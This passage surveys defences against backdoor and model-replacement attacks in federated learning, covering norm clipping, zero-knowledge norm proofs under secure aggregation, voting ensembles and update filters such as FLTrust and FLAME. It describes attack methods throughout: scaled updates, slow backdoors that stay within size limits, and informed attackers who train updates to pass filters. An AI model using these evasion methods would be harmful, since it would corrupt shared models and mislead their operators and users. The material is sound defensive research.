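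With clipping and a realistic number of attackers, accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point on any of the three tasks. Even with 1% of clients malicious, the loss was below one point in most settings. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, accuracy fell by almost five points with clipping but did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Clipping was nevertheless the study's preferred defence for large systems. It takes about as much computing as a plain average, and without an attack the CIFAR-10 model reached 86.6% accuracy with either method, compared with 46.9% with Krum.

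Their figures for plain averaging, the baseline for clipping, are less certain. For handwritten characters with 0.01% of clients manipulating updates, they report a loss of ten percentage points in the introduction but only about two in the results. The CIFAR-10 setting is also unclear, because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client. The experiment presumably simulates an attacker who appears in about one round in 400.

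Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness to how the server selects clients. When attackers are rare, most rounds contain none, and honest training repairs the damage. If a share p of all updates is malicious and the server takes a plain average of clipped updates, the limit a · M implies that attackers can move G by at most p · M per round on average. The table applies this limit to several settings, assuming that all malicious updates point the same way and honest clients undo none of the damage.

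| Setting | Malicious share of updates | Largest total movement in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One of four hospitals, every round | 25% | 250 M |
| 2019 digit test | 3.3% | 33 M |
| 2020 test with photographs of planes | 1% | 10 M |
| 2020 digit test | 0.33% | 3.3 M |
| Phones, attacker changes data only | 0.1% | 1 M |
| Phones, attacker manipulates updates | 0.01% | 0.1 M |

An attacker in a realistic network of phones can change the model far less than the attackers in the experiments could. In a network of four hospitals, clipping offers little protection, because a compromised member can change the model substantially even with updates of ordinary size.

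This does not settle the dispute over rare inputs, because Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test backdoors. They acknowledge that simple label flipping can insert one despite the best existing defences. A backdoor may also require moving the model very little. The distance in the pasta example was 0.67, less than a twentieth of the bound of 15. Over three thousand rounds of training, 0.01% malicious phones could move the model by up to 0.3 M, several times the distance in that example. Whether the backdoor succeeded would then depend on how much of it honest training erased between attacks, which may be very little for rare inputs.

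Wang and colleagues tried attacks as infrequent as one round in 100. They report that these attacks still planted the backdoor if training went on long enough, but do not mention a defence in that test. Neither group tested rare-input backdoors against clipping with as few attackers as Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. For phone networks, the evidence supports clipping as a low-overhead protection against sudden replacement and general sabotage, but slow backdoors on rare inputs remain an open risk.

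### Choosing the bound

*FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes norm clipping as widely used in practice and notes that the server can either fix the bound before training or estimate it during training.

A fixed bound is simple, but no single value suits every system, and the studies above used values from 1.5 to 15. The length of an honest update depends on the model, the learning rate, and how long and on how much data each client trains. An operator could measure honest updates in a trial run and set the bound just above most of them, as the bound of 3 was in the 2019 test. If honest updates become shorter later in training, however, the same bound lets an attacker send an update that is longer relative to the honest ones, at the stage when a backdoor lasts longest.

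An adaptive bound changes with the size of the updates. A simple choice is the median norm in each round, which attackers cannot push above the range of honest norms as long as they are in the minority. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, use a stricter version. Their server first filters out suspicious updates, then shortens any remaining update longer than the median to the length of the shortest update in the round. They argue that a malicious update cut only to the median could still be longer than many honest ones and pull the average towards it.

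Suppose the norms of nine honest updates run from 0.2 to 0.6 in steps of 0.05, and an attacker's update with norm 5 has passed the filter. The median norm is 0.425. The attacker's update would contribute 0.0425 to the average if it were cut to the median, but it contributes only 0.02 when cut to 0.2. The four honest updates longer than the median are also cut to 0.2, and each loses more than half its length. One client with an unusually short update, whether honest or not, could cause them to be cut much further.

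Zhang and colleagues report that the method greatly strengthened some filters in their tests on image data. They expect most honest updates to be shorter than the median, which is less likely when clients' data differ widely and few clients are malicious. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had rejected a median bound for their word predictor because it greatly reduced accuracy.

Adaptive bounds also depend on the norms of individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Zhang and colleagues address this with two servers that do not collude. Each client splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each server, and the servers together estimate the norms from a compressed version of the updates. With a single server, a fixed bound is easier to combine with secure aggregation, because each client can prove cryptographically that the norm of its hidden update is within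 the bound.

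## 2019 to 2026: Enforcing size limits on updates the server cannot read

The server has to know an update's norm to clip the update, but secure aggregation hides the whole update, including its norm. An operator who wants both protections must enforce a size limit on updates that the server cannot see.

In 2019, the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* suggested that range proofs, which show that a hidden number lies between two limits, could make clipping compatible with secure aggregation. Researchers still had to make these proofs efficient enough for large models.

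### An oversized update in a masked sum

Suppose three clients use arithmetic that wraps around at 1,000, so 1,015 becomes 15 and −160 becomes 840. Clients A and B share the mask 310, A and C share 720, and B and C share 145. In each pair, the first client adds the mask and the second subtracts it.

| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +310, +720 | 34 |
| B | 5 | −310, +145 | 840 |
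| C, if honest | 6 | −720, −145 | 141 |
| C, if attacking | 500 | −720, −145 | 635 |

If C is honest, the three numbers add to 1,015, which wraps around to the correct sum of 15. If C attacks, the result is 509. The server cannot tell that 635 hides a large update and 141 a small one, because with the right mask either number could come from any update. A sum of 509 might look suspicious, but the server would not know which client to blame or how much to subtract. It could discard the round, but then an attacker could halt training by repeating the attack.

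### Proving the size of a hidden update

The main remedy combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs. A commitment fixes a value without revealing it: the sender cannot change the value later, and the receiver cannot read it. Most of the systems below use a form of Pedersen commitment, which hides a value v as

g^v · h^r

Here g and h are public elements of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work out the exponents from the result, and r is a secret random number. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values, so the server can add values without seeing them.

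A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a hidden value is true without revealing anything else about it. The client first commits, then answers a random challenge it could not have predicted. If the statement is false, the client has almost no chance of answering correctly. In practice, clients usually compute the challenge by hashing their commitments, which avoids an exchange of messages with the server.

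A round then works as follows:

1. The client clips its update to the bound and rounds the entries to whole numbers, which the cryptography requires.
2. It sends the server a commitment to the update, together with the masked or encrypted update itself.
3. It proves that the committed update is within the bound, and that the masked update contains the same numbers.
4. The server checks the proofs and adds up the updates that pass.

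The second part of step 3 prevents a client from committing to a small update but masking a large one. The server rejects any update without a valid proof, instead of shortening long updates as it does in ordinary clipping.

The server still has to choose the bound. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) suggests that clients report the norms of their updates and that the server set the bound at 1.5 times the median. The server does not need to verify the reports, because a minority of false reports cannot shift the median much. Clients do give up a little privacy by reporting their norms.

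### The norm proof in Armadillo

Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, base their proof of the L2 norm, the ordinary length of a vector, on the fact that every non-negative whole number is a sum of four squares. An update x has a norm of at most B exactly when B² − ‖x‖² is not negative. In that case, the client can find four whole numbers such that

B² = ‖x‖² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄²

Suppose the bound is 7 and the update is (3, 5, 1). The squares of its entries add up to 35, which is 14 less than 7² = 49, and 14 = 3² + 2² + 1² + 0². The client commits to all seven numbers and proves that their squares add up to 49. If an update is longer than 7, the squares of its entries already add up to more than 49, and adding more squares cannot lower the total.

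The proof repeatedly halves the length of its vectors, so it stays short even for long updates. An update with 16,000 entries takes about 14 halvings.

However, the proof only checks the equation in arithmetic that wraps around. With a limit of 1,000, a total of 1,049 also counts as 49. The update (32, 5, 0) has a norm of about 32, but its squares add up to 1,049, so it would pass with four zeros as the extra numbers. The client must therefore also prove that no single entry is large enough to cause wraparound. For an update with ℓ entries and arithmetic that wraps around at q, Armadillo requires every entry, including the four extra ones, to be smaller than

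√( q / (2ℓ + 8) )

The ℓ + 4 squares then add up to less than q/2, so their sum cannot wrap around. In the example the limit is about 8.5, so the honest client's numbers pass and the 32 fails.

This second proof can be very rough. Armadillo's q has 253 binary digits, so the limit for 16,000 entries has 36 decimal digits, while no honest entry in its tests has more than 6. A proof based on random combinations of the entries is enough, and it takes little computation. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of proof. Its margin of error for 16,000 entries is a factor of at least 320,000, which still leaves ample room below the limit.

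The sum of all updates must not wrap around either, so Armadillo, which allows up to 5,000 clients, limits each entry to between −6 and 6. Clients therefore have to round each parameter's change to one of 13 values.

### RoFL, EIFFeL, ACORN and Armadillo

RoFL adds proofs to an existing system of cancelling masks. Its clients make a separate commitment for every parameter, which makes proving slow and uploads large. With 262,000 parameters, proving an L2 bound took a client 157 seconds on a powerful cloud machine and 514 seconds on a weak one. The client uploaded 75 MB, 72 times as much as without any cryptography, and the server spent about 20 seconds checking each client. Lycklama and colleagues tested models with up to 818,000 parameters, although they extrapolated the L2 figures for the larger ones.

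They enforced a different bound, which limits each parameter separately, faster by checking only a random selection of parameters, chosen by the server after the clients have committed. This reduced the client's time from 154 seconds to 9, on the assumption that a harmful update exceeds the bound in at least 0.5% of its parameters. They consider an attack through fewer parameters conceivable but extremely difficult. But Bell and colleagues reject random checks in another system because large changes to one or a few entries can corrupt a model. Random checks do not work for L2 bounds, since a single unchecked entry could cause wraparound.

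If a RoFL client uses inconsistent masks, the server has to abandon the round and start again with other clients. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) points out that a system which can only detect bad input lets attackers block training. If attackers control 0.01% of the phones in a large network and each round uses 6,500 of them, about 48% of rounds contain at least one compromised phone, which could force the server to start over.

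EIFFeL instead removes bad updates and keeps the rest. Each client splits its update and proof into shares and distributes them among the other clients, who check the proof together without seeing the update. Any sufficiently large group of clients can check a proof, so the server can use the extra reports to correct false ones from malicious clients. EIFFeL can enforce a size limit or any other public test that can be written as additions and multiplications. With 100 clients, a tenth of them malicious, a model for recognising handwritten digits took 2.4 seconds per round to train and became as accurate as one trained without attackers.

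However, the work grows with the square of the number of clients. Bell and colleagues report that each client uploaded 94 MB with 100 clients and only 10,000 parameters. They estimate that each client would have to upload 240 GB with 1,000 clients and 262,000 parameters.

ACORN reduces the upload by using one short commitment for a whole update instead of one for each parameter. The masks must also cancel, and proving this client by client would add too much overhead, so the clients jointly prove that their masks add up to the correct total. In the ACORN-detect version, a client with 262,000 parameters needed about 76 seconds on a laptop and uploaded 841 KB. A phone took roughly three times as long. This version proves a limit on each parameter, and adding an L2 bound caused little extra overhead in training tests. With an 818,000-parameter text model, a round took a client 520 seconds with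 the L2 proof and 285 seconds without it. Nearly all of those 285 seconds went to ordinary training.

ACORN-detect cannot identify the cheating client. A second version, ACORN-robust, has both clients in each pair commit to their shared mask, so that a mismatch exposes a cheat. If both clients in a pair are malicious, their commitments may match, and the server needs more rounds of messages to handle this. Bell and colleagues did not benchmark ACORN-robust.

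Armadillo also removes cheaters, but needs only three rounds of messages. Each client encrypts its update with a short key. The server adds up the encrypted updates. A committee of about 500 clients gives the server the sum of the keys, which decrypts only the sum of the updates. A committee member who receives a false share of a key can prove this to the server, which then excludes the sender.

Fewer rounds save time because the server has to wait for slow clients in each one. A protocol that tolerates 10% dropouts in total can lose about 3.3% of clients in each of three rounds but only 1.1% in each of nine, so with nine rounds the server must also wait longer in each round. In simulations with 1,000 clients, Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds and ACORN-robust took at least 203 to 341 seconds.

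The systems in the table differ in hardware, number of clients and type of bound, so only large differences between their figures are meaningful. EIFFeL's time and upload figures come from separate tests.

| System | Entries in the update | Client's time | Client's upload | Highest dropout rate considered | Response to a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | 262,000 | 157 to 514 s | 75 MB | 33% | Abandons the round |
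| EIFFeL | 10,000 | 2.4 s per round | 94 MB | 5% | Removes the update |
| ACORN-detect | 262,000 | 76 s | 0.84 MB | 33% | Abandons the round |
| ACORN-robust | 262,000 | Not measured | 1.35 MB | 33% | Removes the update |
| Armadillo | 16,000 | 15 s | 0.66 MB | 10% | Removes the update |

ACORN-robust's upload figure is an estimate for 5% dropouts and malicious clients, and it rises to 14 MB at 33%. Armadillo's figures are low partly because its test updates are short. It sends 32 bytes for each entry, so an update with 262,000 entries would take 8.4 MB, ten times ACORN-detect's upload. Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models on phones and similar devices, and exclude large language models from its scope.

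The clients' proofs also complicate the privacy guarantee. Armadillo guarantees privacy only against a server that follows the protocol while trying to learn clients' data. Ma and colleagues argue that the usual way of proving privacy against a server that breaks the protocol fails once clients must also prove statements about their masks, and that neither RoFL nor ACORN-detect has a formal proof that overcomes this. Bell and colleagues state that the full version of their paper contains one for ACORN-detect.

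### Malicious updates that pass the check

A valid proof shows that an update is within the size limit, but the client may not have trained on real data, and the update may still contain a backdoor.

Lycklama and colleagues found that a single client could plant a backdoor in one round by scaling its update by 30 on handwritten digits, or by 100 on CIFAR-10. Norm bounds of 4 and 5 stopped this attack, even when the attacker adapted its training to the bound. But an attacker who took part in every round could slowly insert a backdoor on rare inputs while staying within the bound. Its success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds on the digits and 500 on CIFAR-10. For backdoors on common inputs, the success rate stayed below 10%.

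They conclude that size limits are still worth enforcing, because an attacker is much more likely to get one phone into one round than to keep a phone in every round. They estimate that the slow attack would require controlling more than 1% of clients.

### Splitting updates between two servers

Two servers can also clip hidden updates themselves, so clients don't have to prove anything. In Zhang and colleagues' system, each client splits its update into two parts that add up to the original and gives one to each server. To shorten the update, both servers multiply their parts by the same factor, and neither needs to know the original update. For example, if an update of 5 is split into 40 and −35, multiplying both parts by 0.04 gives 1.6 and −1.4, which add up to 0.2.

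The servers first need to estimate the updates' norms and the distances between them. Doing this on the full hidden updates would require the servers to exchange a huge amount of data, so Zhang and colleagues compress the updates. Both servers use the same public table of random +1s and −1s, and each number in the compressed update is a sum of the original entries multiplied by those signs. Each server can compute its part alone. For 32 clients, this reduces 11 million parameters to 2,332 numbers, while most likely keeping squared distances within about 10% of their true values.

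They tested the method with a backdoor filter called FLAME on a model of that size. The servers' running time fell from 14,840 seconds per round to 133, and the data they exchanged fell from about 17 terabytes to under 4 gigabytes. The model has nearly 700 times as many parameters as the longest updates in Armadillo's tests. The servers can also run filters that would be hard to express as a client's proof.

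The servers learn the factor by which they shorten each update. This reveals which accepted clients sent updates longer than the median, and roughly how the lengths of those updates compare, though Zhang and colleagues argue that it does not reveal the norm itself. They say the factors could be hidden too, with some added overhead.

A more basic difficulty is that the two servers could recover every update by combining their parts. Companies in the field told Lycklama and colleagues that organisations had struggled to set up independent servers, even with an outside non-profit. Zhang and colleagues also assume that both servers follow the protocol. In *SCIF*, Su, Bangalore and colleagues point out that several earlier multi-server systems mainly protect privacy when a server is malicious, and no longer guarantee valid inputs. An attacker who controlled a client and one server might then get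 an oversized update accepted.

### Training separate models that vote

Another approach limits what an attacker gains from a successful replacement. The server divides the clients into groups, trains a separate model for each group and decides each prediction by a vote among the models. An attacker who replaces one group's model controls only one vote, however much they scale their update.

*CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) treats a backdoor combined with model replacement as its main threat. It measures protection by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the vote is guaranteed to classify correctly despite m malicious clients. If each client belongs to one group, m malicious clients can control at most m votes. In the worst case, all of those votes switch from the correct answer to its closest rival, and each switch reduces the lead by two. An input therefore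 counts as safe if the correct answer leads by at least 2m votes, after a small adjustment for ties.

Suppose 20 models vote, with 13 choosing the correct answer and four choosing its closest rival. Four malicious clients in different groups could change the count to nine against eight. The correct answer would still win, but a fifth malicious client in another group could reverse the result.

An earlier method assigns clients to groups at random by hashing their identifiers. This works with secure aggregation within each group, since the server needs only each group's sum. But when clients hold different classes of images, a group may lack some classes, and the certified accuracy then depends heavily on the random assignment. CARVY-FL is designed to give every group a mixture of client types. Each client trains the starting model for one pass over its data, and the server uses the resulting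 updates to sort clients by type and spread each type across the groups. In image tests, CARVY-FL tolerated nearly twice as many malicious clients as random grouping.

To do this, the server has to read an individual update from every client, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. Nakada and colleagues assume an honest server. The sorting step may also weaken the guarantee, because a malicious client could affect which groups other clients join by sending a misleading first update. With random assignment, a client cannot influence anyone else's group.

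Voting also needs more groups than attackers, and each group needs enough data to train a useful model. An attacker with 0.01% of 35.5 million phones would control 3,550, so protecting against the worst case would take more than 7,000 separate models, all of which would have to run for every prediction. With only four hospitals, giving each its own vote would mean training four separate models and giving up federated training.

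## 2020 to 2026: Filtering, trusted data and combined defences

A limit on the size of updates cannot stop a backdoor whose update stays within the limit. Since 2020, researchers have therefore built defences that also compare the directions of updates, meaning which parameters each update raises or lowers and in what proportion. Scaling up an update changes its length but not its direction, so a test of direction alone gives the same result for any scaling factor. The server can compare each update with one of its own or with those of the other clients.

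### A trusted dataset on the server

In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server collects a small trusted dataset, with 100 examples in most of the paper's tests, and trains G on it in every round as a client would. It then judges the clients' updates against the resulting update, u₀.

The server measures agreement by cosine similarity:

cos(uᵢ, u₀) = (uᵢ · u₀) / (‖uᵢ‖ · ‖u₀‖)

This is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Each client's trust score, tᵢ, is its cosine similarity, or zero if that is negative. The server rescales every update to the length of u₀ and averages the results, using the trust scores as weights:

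G_new = G + η · Σ tᵢ · (‖u₀‖ / ‖uᵢ‖) · uᵢ / Σ tᵢ

Here η is the server's learning rate. Client i's effective weight is therefore

aᵢ = η · tᵢ · ‖u₀‖ / (‖uᵢ‖ · Σ tⱼ)

The formula divides each client's effective weight by the length of its update. An attacker who makes its update 100 times longer therefore makes its weight 100 times smaller, and G moves exactly as far as before. The 2017 lemma does not apply because it assumes a fixed weight. Reporting a false data count doesn't help the attacker either, because the formula ignores data counts.

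Suppose η is 1 and u₀ has a length of 0.4. Nine honest updates each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with u₀, and the attacker's update has a similarity of 0.1. The attacker's update gets 0.1/4.6 of the total weight, or about 2%, and moves G by less than 0.01, whether its length is 5 or 5,000.

Cao and colleagues tested the method against scaled backdoor updates on six datasets. For CIFAR-10 they used 100 clients, all of which took part in every round. Twenty were attackers, and each multiplied its update by 100. The figures are percentages.

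| Server's rule | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 84 | 10 | 100 |
| Krum | 46 | 56 | 7 |
| Trimmed mean | 76 | 78 | 96 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 75 | 75 | 96 |
| FLTrust | 82 | 82 | 2 |

When the server takes the plain mean of the updates, 20 attackers who each attempt full replacement push the model 20 times too far, which probably explains why accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. The trimmed mean stopped the attack in Dao and colleagues' single-round test but failed here, where twice the share of clients attacked in each of 1,500 rounds. With FLTrust, the attack success rate was at most 3% on all six datasets.

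Rescaling was essential to this result. When Cao and colleagues left it out on a digit task and kept only the trust scores, scaled updates reduced accuracy to 6%. When the server shortened long updates but did not lengthen short ones, accuracy was 94% and the attack success rate 1%, almost the same as with the full method. FLTrust therefore works against scaling much like norm clipping with a bound that the server sets from its own training in each round.

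### What the trusted data must look like

The trusted dataset can be small because the server uses it to judge updates, not to train the final model. A model trained only on the 100 trusted digits reached 79% accuracy, compared with 95% for FLTrust. Larger datasets of up to 500 examples improved the results only slightly.

However, the trusted examples have to resemble the clients' data. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing a growing share of the trusted images from a single class. On CIFAR-10, with an attacker who knew the defence, accuracy fell from 80% with balanced data to 73% when 40% of the images came from one class, and to 32% when 60% did. When 80% did, the model was no better than guessing, even without an attack.

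In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider such a dataset unrealistic because the server cannot determine how data are distributed across devices it cannot inspect. Cao and colleagues had already argued that 100 examples are cheap to collect by hand, for instance by having Google employees type on Gboard. That is plausible for a keyboard, though employees may not write like the public. It is harder for hospitals, because a representative sample would have to include patients from every participating hospital.

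Dou and colleagues have the server record the global models from the early rounds and construct an artificial dataset on which training would produce a similar sequence of models. The server then measures the error of each client's model on this dataset, assuming that malicious models make larger errors. In one version, it accepts only clients whose error is below the median, so it rejects about half of them even if all are honest. A second version groups clients by error and looks for outliers. The early global models must be clean, so the server has to filter the first rounds by clustering instead, which assumes that most clients are honest.

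FLTrust does not need an honest majority. On the digit task, it kept the success rate of scaled backdoors close to zero even when 95% of clients were malicious. Cao and colleagues also prove that the final model stays within a bounded distance of the best one for any number of attackers, but the proof assumes that the problem is strongly convex and that clients' data come from the same source as the trusted examples.

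The experiments did not include a backdoor attacker who knew the defence. The attacker who knew it tried to lower accuracy on all inputs, and the backdoor attacker used ordinary scaling. The untested case is harder to defend against because 100 ordinary examples are unlikely to include the attacker's triggers, and an update can agree with the server's on ordinary inputs while changing the model's answers on rare ones. An honest client with unusual data may get a score of zero if its update points away from the server's.

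### Clustering updates by direction

A server without trusted data can compare the clients' updates with one another. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, designed their defence for systems in which more than half of the clients are honest. In each round, the server takes four steps:

1. It measures the difference in direction between every pair of clients.
2. It looks for one cluster containing more than half of the clients and discards everyone outside it.
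3. It clips each remaining update to the median norm of all the updates, including those it has just discarded.
4. It averages the clipped updates with equal weights and adds random noise to the result.

Earlier filters split the updates into two groups and discarded the smaller one. This method removes honest clients when nobody is attacking. It can also fail if attackers insert several backdoors at once, because some malicious updates may end up in the honest group. FLAME requires only that honest clients form the largest cluster, so it allows the malicious updates to differ from one another in any number of ways.

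Clipping limits scaled updates that point in an ordinary direction. Basing the clipping bound on the norms of all clients keeps it within the honest range even if the filter has removed honest clients. Noise is meant to remove what remains of the backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues expect the filter to catch the most harmful malicious models, so that less noise is enough for the rest. They do not expect it to catch every malicious model, since an attacker controls both the length and the direction of its update.

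Their formula for the standard deviation of the noise is

σ = (S/ε) · √(2 · ln(1.25/δ))

where S is the clipping bound, and ε and δ are the settings of differential privacy. They present a theorem that a model with this much noise is free of backdoors. The theorem depends on treating a sufficiently private model as backdoor-free by definition, and the supporting proof covers only linear models.

The formula also gives far too much noise at settings that would offer real privacy. With ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 1.6 times the median update length, and the server adds noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter. In a network with 11 million parameters, the noise vector would be more than 5,000 times as long as a typical update. A useful model therefore needs a far larger ε, at which the formal guarantee means little, so FLAME's protection has to be judged by experiment.

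An implementer should also check whether the server compares updates or whole local models in the first step. Nguyen and colleagues correctly write that scaling does not affect the angles between updates, but their printed algorithm compares whole local models. Scaling an update does change the direction of the whole model, because it adds more of the update to the same global model G.

### Filters published in 2026

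The main drawback of clustering is that honest clients with unusual data also fall outside the cluster. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 20 clients with non-IID data, four of them malicious, that all took part in every round. FLAME detected practically all the attackers but also rejected 31% to 32% of the honest clients.

At this rate, FLAME was keeping about as few clients as its design allows. With 20 clients, the smallest cluster it accepts has 11 members. If all 11 are honest, the server rejects the four attackers and five of the 16 honest clients (31%).

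Abacha and colleagues tried to reduce these errors. Their server first finds the five layers in which the clients' updates disagree most, and clusters clients on those layers alone, because a backdoor tends to be concentrated in a few layers. A second check, which averages each client's score over past rounds, removes suspicious clients from the trusted group and readmits some of those outside it. For each remaining suspect, the server replaces the five layers with those of the most similar trusted client and gives the resulting model 30% of the normal weight.

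The table gives results in per cent. Accuracy is averaged over three backdoor attacks.

| Dataset | Honest clients flagged, FedSurrogate | Honest clients flagged, FLAME | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, FedSurrogate | Accuracy, FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.1 to 1.2 | 31.9 to 32.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.1 to 1.2 | 31.4 to 31.5 | 90.1 | 88.8 | 86.8 |
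| CIFAR-10 | 5.2 to 9.1 | 31.9 | 90.1 | 87.7 | 83.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.3 to 7.9 | 31.9 | 69.8 | 66.7 | 56.8 |

Both defences kept the attack success rate to about 2% or less, so false alarms made little difference to security. They did lower accuracy substantially, especially on CIFAR-100. A server that discards a third of the honest clients may lose much of the information about some of that dataset's 100 classes.

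Other filters in the same tests were less reliable. AlignIns, a direction filter from 2025, kept the attack success rate to 0.2% on CIFAR-100, but the rate reached about 95% on Fashion-MNIST.

FedSurrogate's own figures also need some caution. Abacha and colleagues chose its main threshold by measuring detection errors on CIFAR-10, which requires knowing which clients are attackers. A real operator does not know this, and a poorly chosen threshold raised the false-alarm rate to about 25%. They also give contradictory accounts of whether a high alignment score indicates an honest or a suspicious client. Because the method relies on scores from past rounds, it suits institutions better than phones that take part once or twice.

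Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAROS*, tested their filter directly against model replacement. The server scales all updates to a standard size, then raises each entry to a power while keeping its sign. With a power of 2, entries of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, so the largest changes stand out more. The server uses a higher power when the updates are close together, since a hidden backdoor then shows up only in small differences. It then finds a core group of clients most similar to everyone else and accepts a set number of clients closest to the centre of that group.

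In their tests, the server chose 20 of 200 clients per round. The figures are attack success rates under model replacement, in per cent.

| Server's rule | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 65.2 | 95.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 2.9 | 35.9 |
| Clipping with weak noise | 19.1 | 9.2 |
| Scope | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| FAROS | 0.5 | 1.8 |

FAROS builds on an earlier filter, Scope. FAROS had almost no effect on accuracy, which was 85.1% on CIFAR-10 compared with 85.2% for the mean. FAROS's small lead over Scope is uncertain because several success rates in the text differ from those in the tables by one to two percentage points or more. Hu and colleagues do not report how many honest clients the filter rejects.

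Their algorithm also does not limit the size of updates. The server uses the rescaled updates only to choose clients, then averages the accepted updates at their original size. If a scaled update passed the direction test, it would have its full effect, as scaled updates did when Cao and colleagues removed rescaling from FLTrust. Such a filter is therefore best combined with clipping.

### One informed client in twenty

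Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker who knows which check a server uses can train its model to pass that check. Fenaux and colleagues measured how much this weakens commonly used defences. They assumed a worst-case attacker who knows the server's rule and all its settings, and who sees every honest update before sending its own. They compared this assumption to the one in cryptography, where designers assume that an attacker knows everything except the key.

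In their main experiment, 20 clients trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. For each defence, they looked for the smallest number of malicious clients that could break it, where breaking it apparently meant an attack success rate above 50%. The table gives averages over three runs, in per cent except for the number of clients.

| Defence | Malicious clients needed | Attack success rate | Main-task accuracy | Attack success rate with eight |
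|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6 | 83.0 | 99.99 |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 90.5 | 87.9 | 99.97 |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 99.98 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 1 | 87.5 | 79.0 | 98.7 |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 99.8 | 83.5 | 99.99 |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9 | 76.2 | 99.3 |

Norm bounding here means norm clipping. Its failure is consistent with the earlier evidence on slow backdoors. One client in 20 sends 5% of all updates, so in 1,000 rounds it can move the model by up to 50 times the bound. Krum's theorem covers up to eight attackers among 20 clients, but not backdoors, and one attacker was enough to defeat Krum here.

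Median-of-means, as tested here, divides the clients into random groups, averages each group's updates and takes the coordinate-wise median of the averages. It withstood one attacker but not two. Two attackers can shift the median only slightly in any one parameter, but a network has millions of parameters, and the shifts can all contribute to the backdoor. A shift of 0.0001 in each of 11 million parameters moves the model a Euclidean distance of about 0.33. Repeating the procedure with ten random groupings and averaging the results did not help.

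Multi-Metrics, which scores clients by cosine similarity and two measures of distance, was the hardest of the defences to defeat, but four attackers succeeded even without using the false data counts described earlier.

Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks against 13 defences but tested them on only these seven, counting the repeated version of median-of-means separately. They expect the other six defences to fail because those rest on similar principles. That is reasonable for combinations that contain Krum, but it remains a prediction for newer filters such as AlignIns.

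### The argument for combining two kinds of defence

To explain these failures, Fenaux and colleagues describe each attack by a single number, its deviation:

d = ‖expected honest update − expected malicious update‖

This report uses d instead of their δ to avoid confusion with the δ of differential privacy. Filters, robust aggregation rules and size limits work best when d is large, since a very different update is easy to detect or cut down. But any rule that lets the model learn has to accept some variation, so a backdoor with a small enough d gets through.

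Cleaning the global model after aggregation works best against weak backdoors. In one version, the server fine-tunes the model on a little clean data, which moves it towards a model trained without the backdoor. A few steps remove a weak backdoor, but removing a strong one takes so much training that the model also loses what it learned from the clients.

Suppose a filter stops every attack with deviation d above 3, and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with d below 2. An attacker can succeed with a deviation of 2.5. If better fine-tuning could remove backdoors up to 4, the two ranges would overlap and no deviation would let the attacker succeed. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences achieves this. They call the fine-tuning the hammer and the filter the anvil.

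Some researchers argue that adding more of the same kind of defence helps little. In their view, FLAME's clustering and clipping both target large deviations, and its noise protects only against a few attackers, so a larger group of attackers with small deviations can still succeed.

Their cleaning method adapts an older one called super-fine-tuning, which repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate to remove a backdoor. In federated models, the high rates often destroyed the network, so they clipped the gradients during fine-tuning. The server used 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the training data, slightly less than the average client held. More data brought almost no further benefit. The server cannot measure the success rate of a backdoor it does not know about, but choosing the point in fine-tuning with the highest ordinary accuracy worked just as well in every combination tested.

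### How the combined defences performed

Fenaux and colleagues tried up to eight attackers and could not break the defence in the first three rows, so those rates are for eight attackers. The other rates are for the number of attackers that broke the pair.

| Defence combined with fine-tuning | Attackers needed without fine-tuning | Attackers needed with it | Attack success rate (%) | Main-task accuracy (%) |
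|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7 | 74.9 |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9 | 76.0 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5 | 79.6 |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 4 | 67.9 | 83.5 |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 84.7 | 79.1 |
| Repeated median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 94.3 | 81.2 |

The pairs in the first three rows withstood attacks by 40% of the clients, whereas each filter alone failed against four or fewer attackers and fine-tuning alone failed against one. They also withstood eight attackers when clients held non-IID data, and again on handwritten digits.

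However, they did not remove the backdoor completely. Against simpler attacks that did not adapt to the defence, the attack success rate was mostly between 3% and 4%, which is probably close to how often a clean model gives the attacker's answer by mistake. Against the informed attacker, it was 14% to 36%. A backdoor that works on one trigger input in three could still be useful to an attacker who can try several times.

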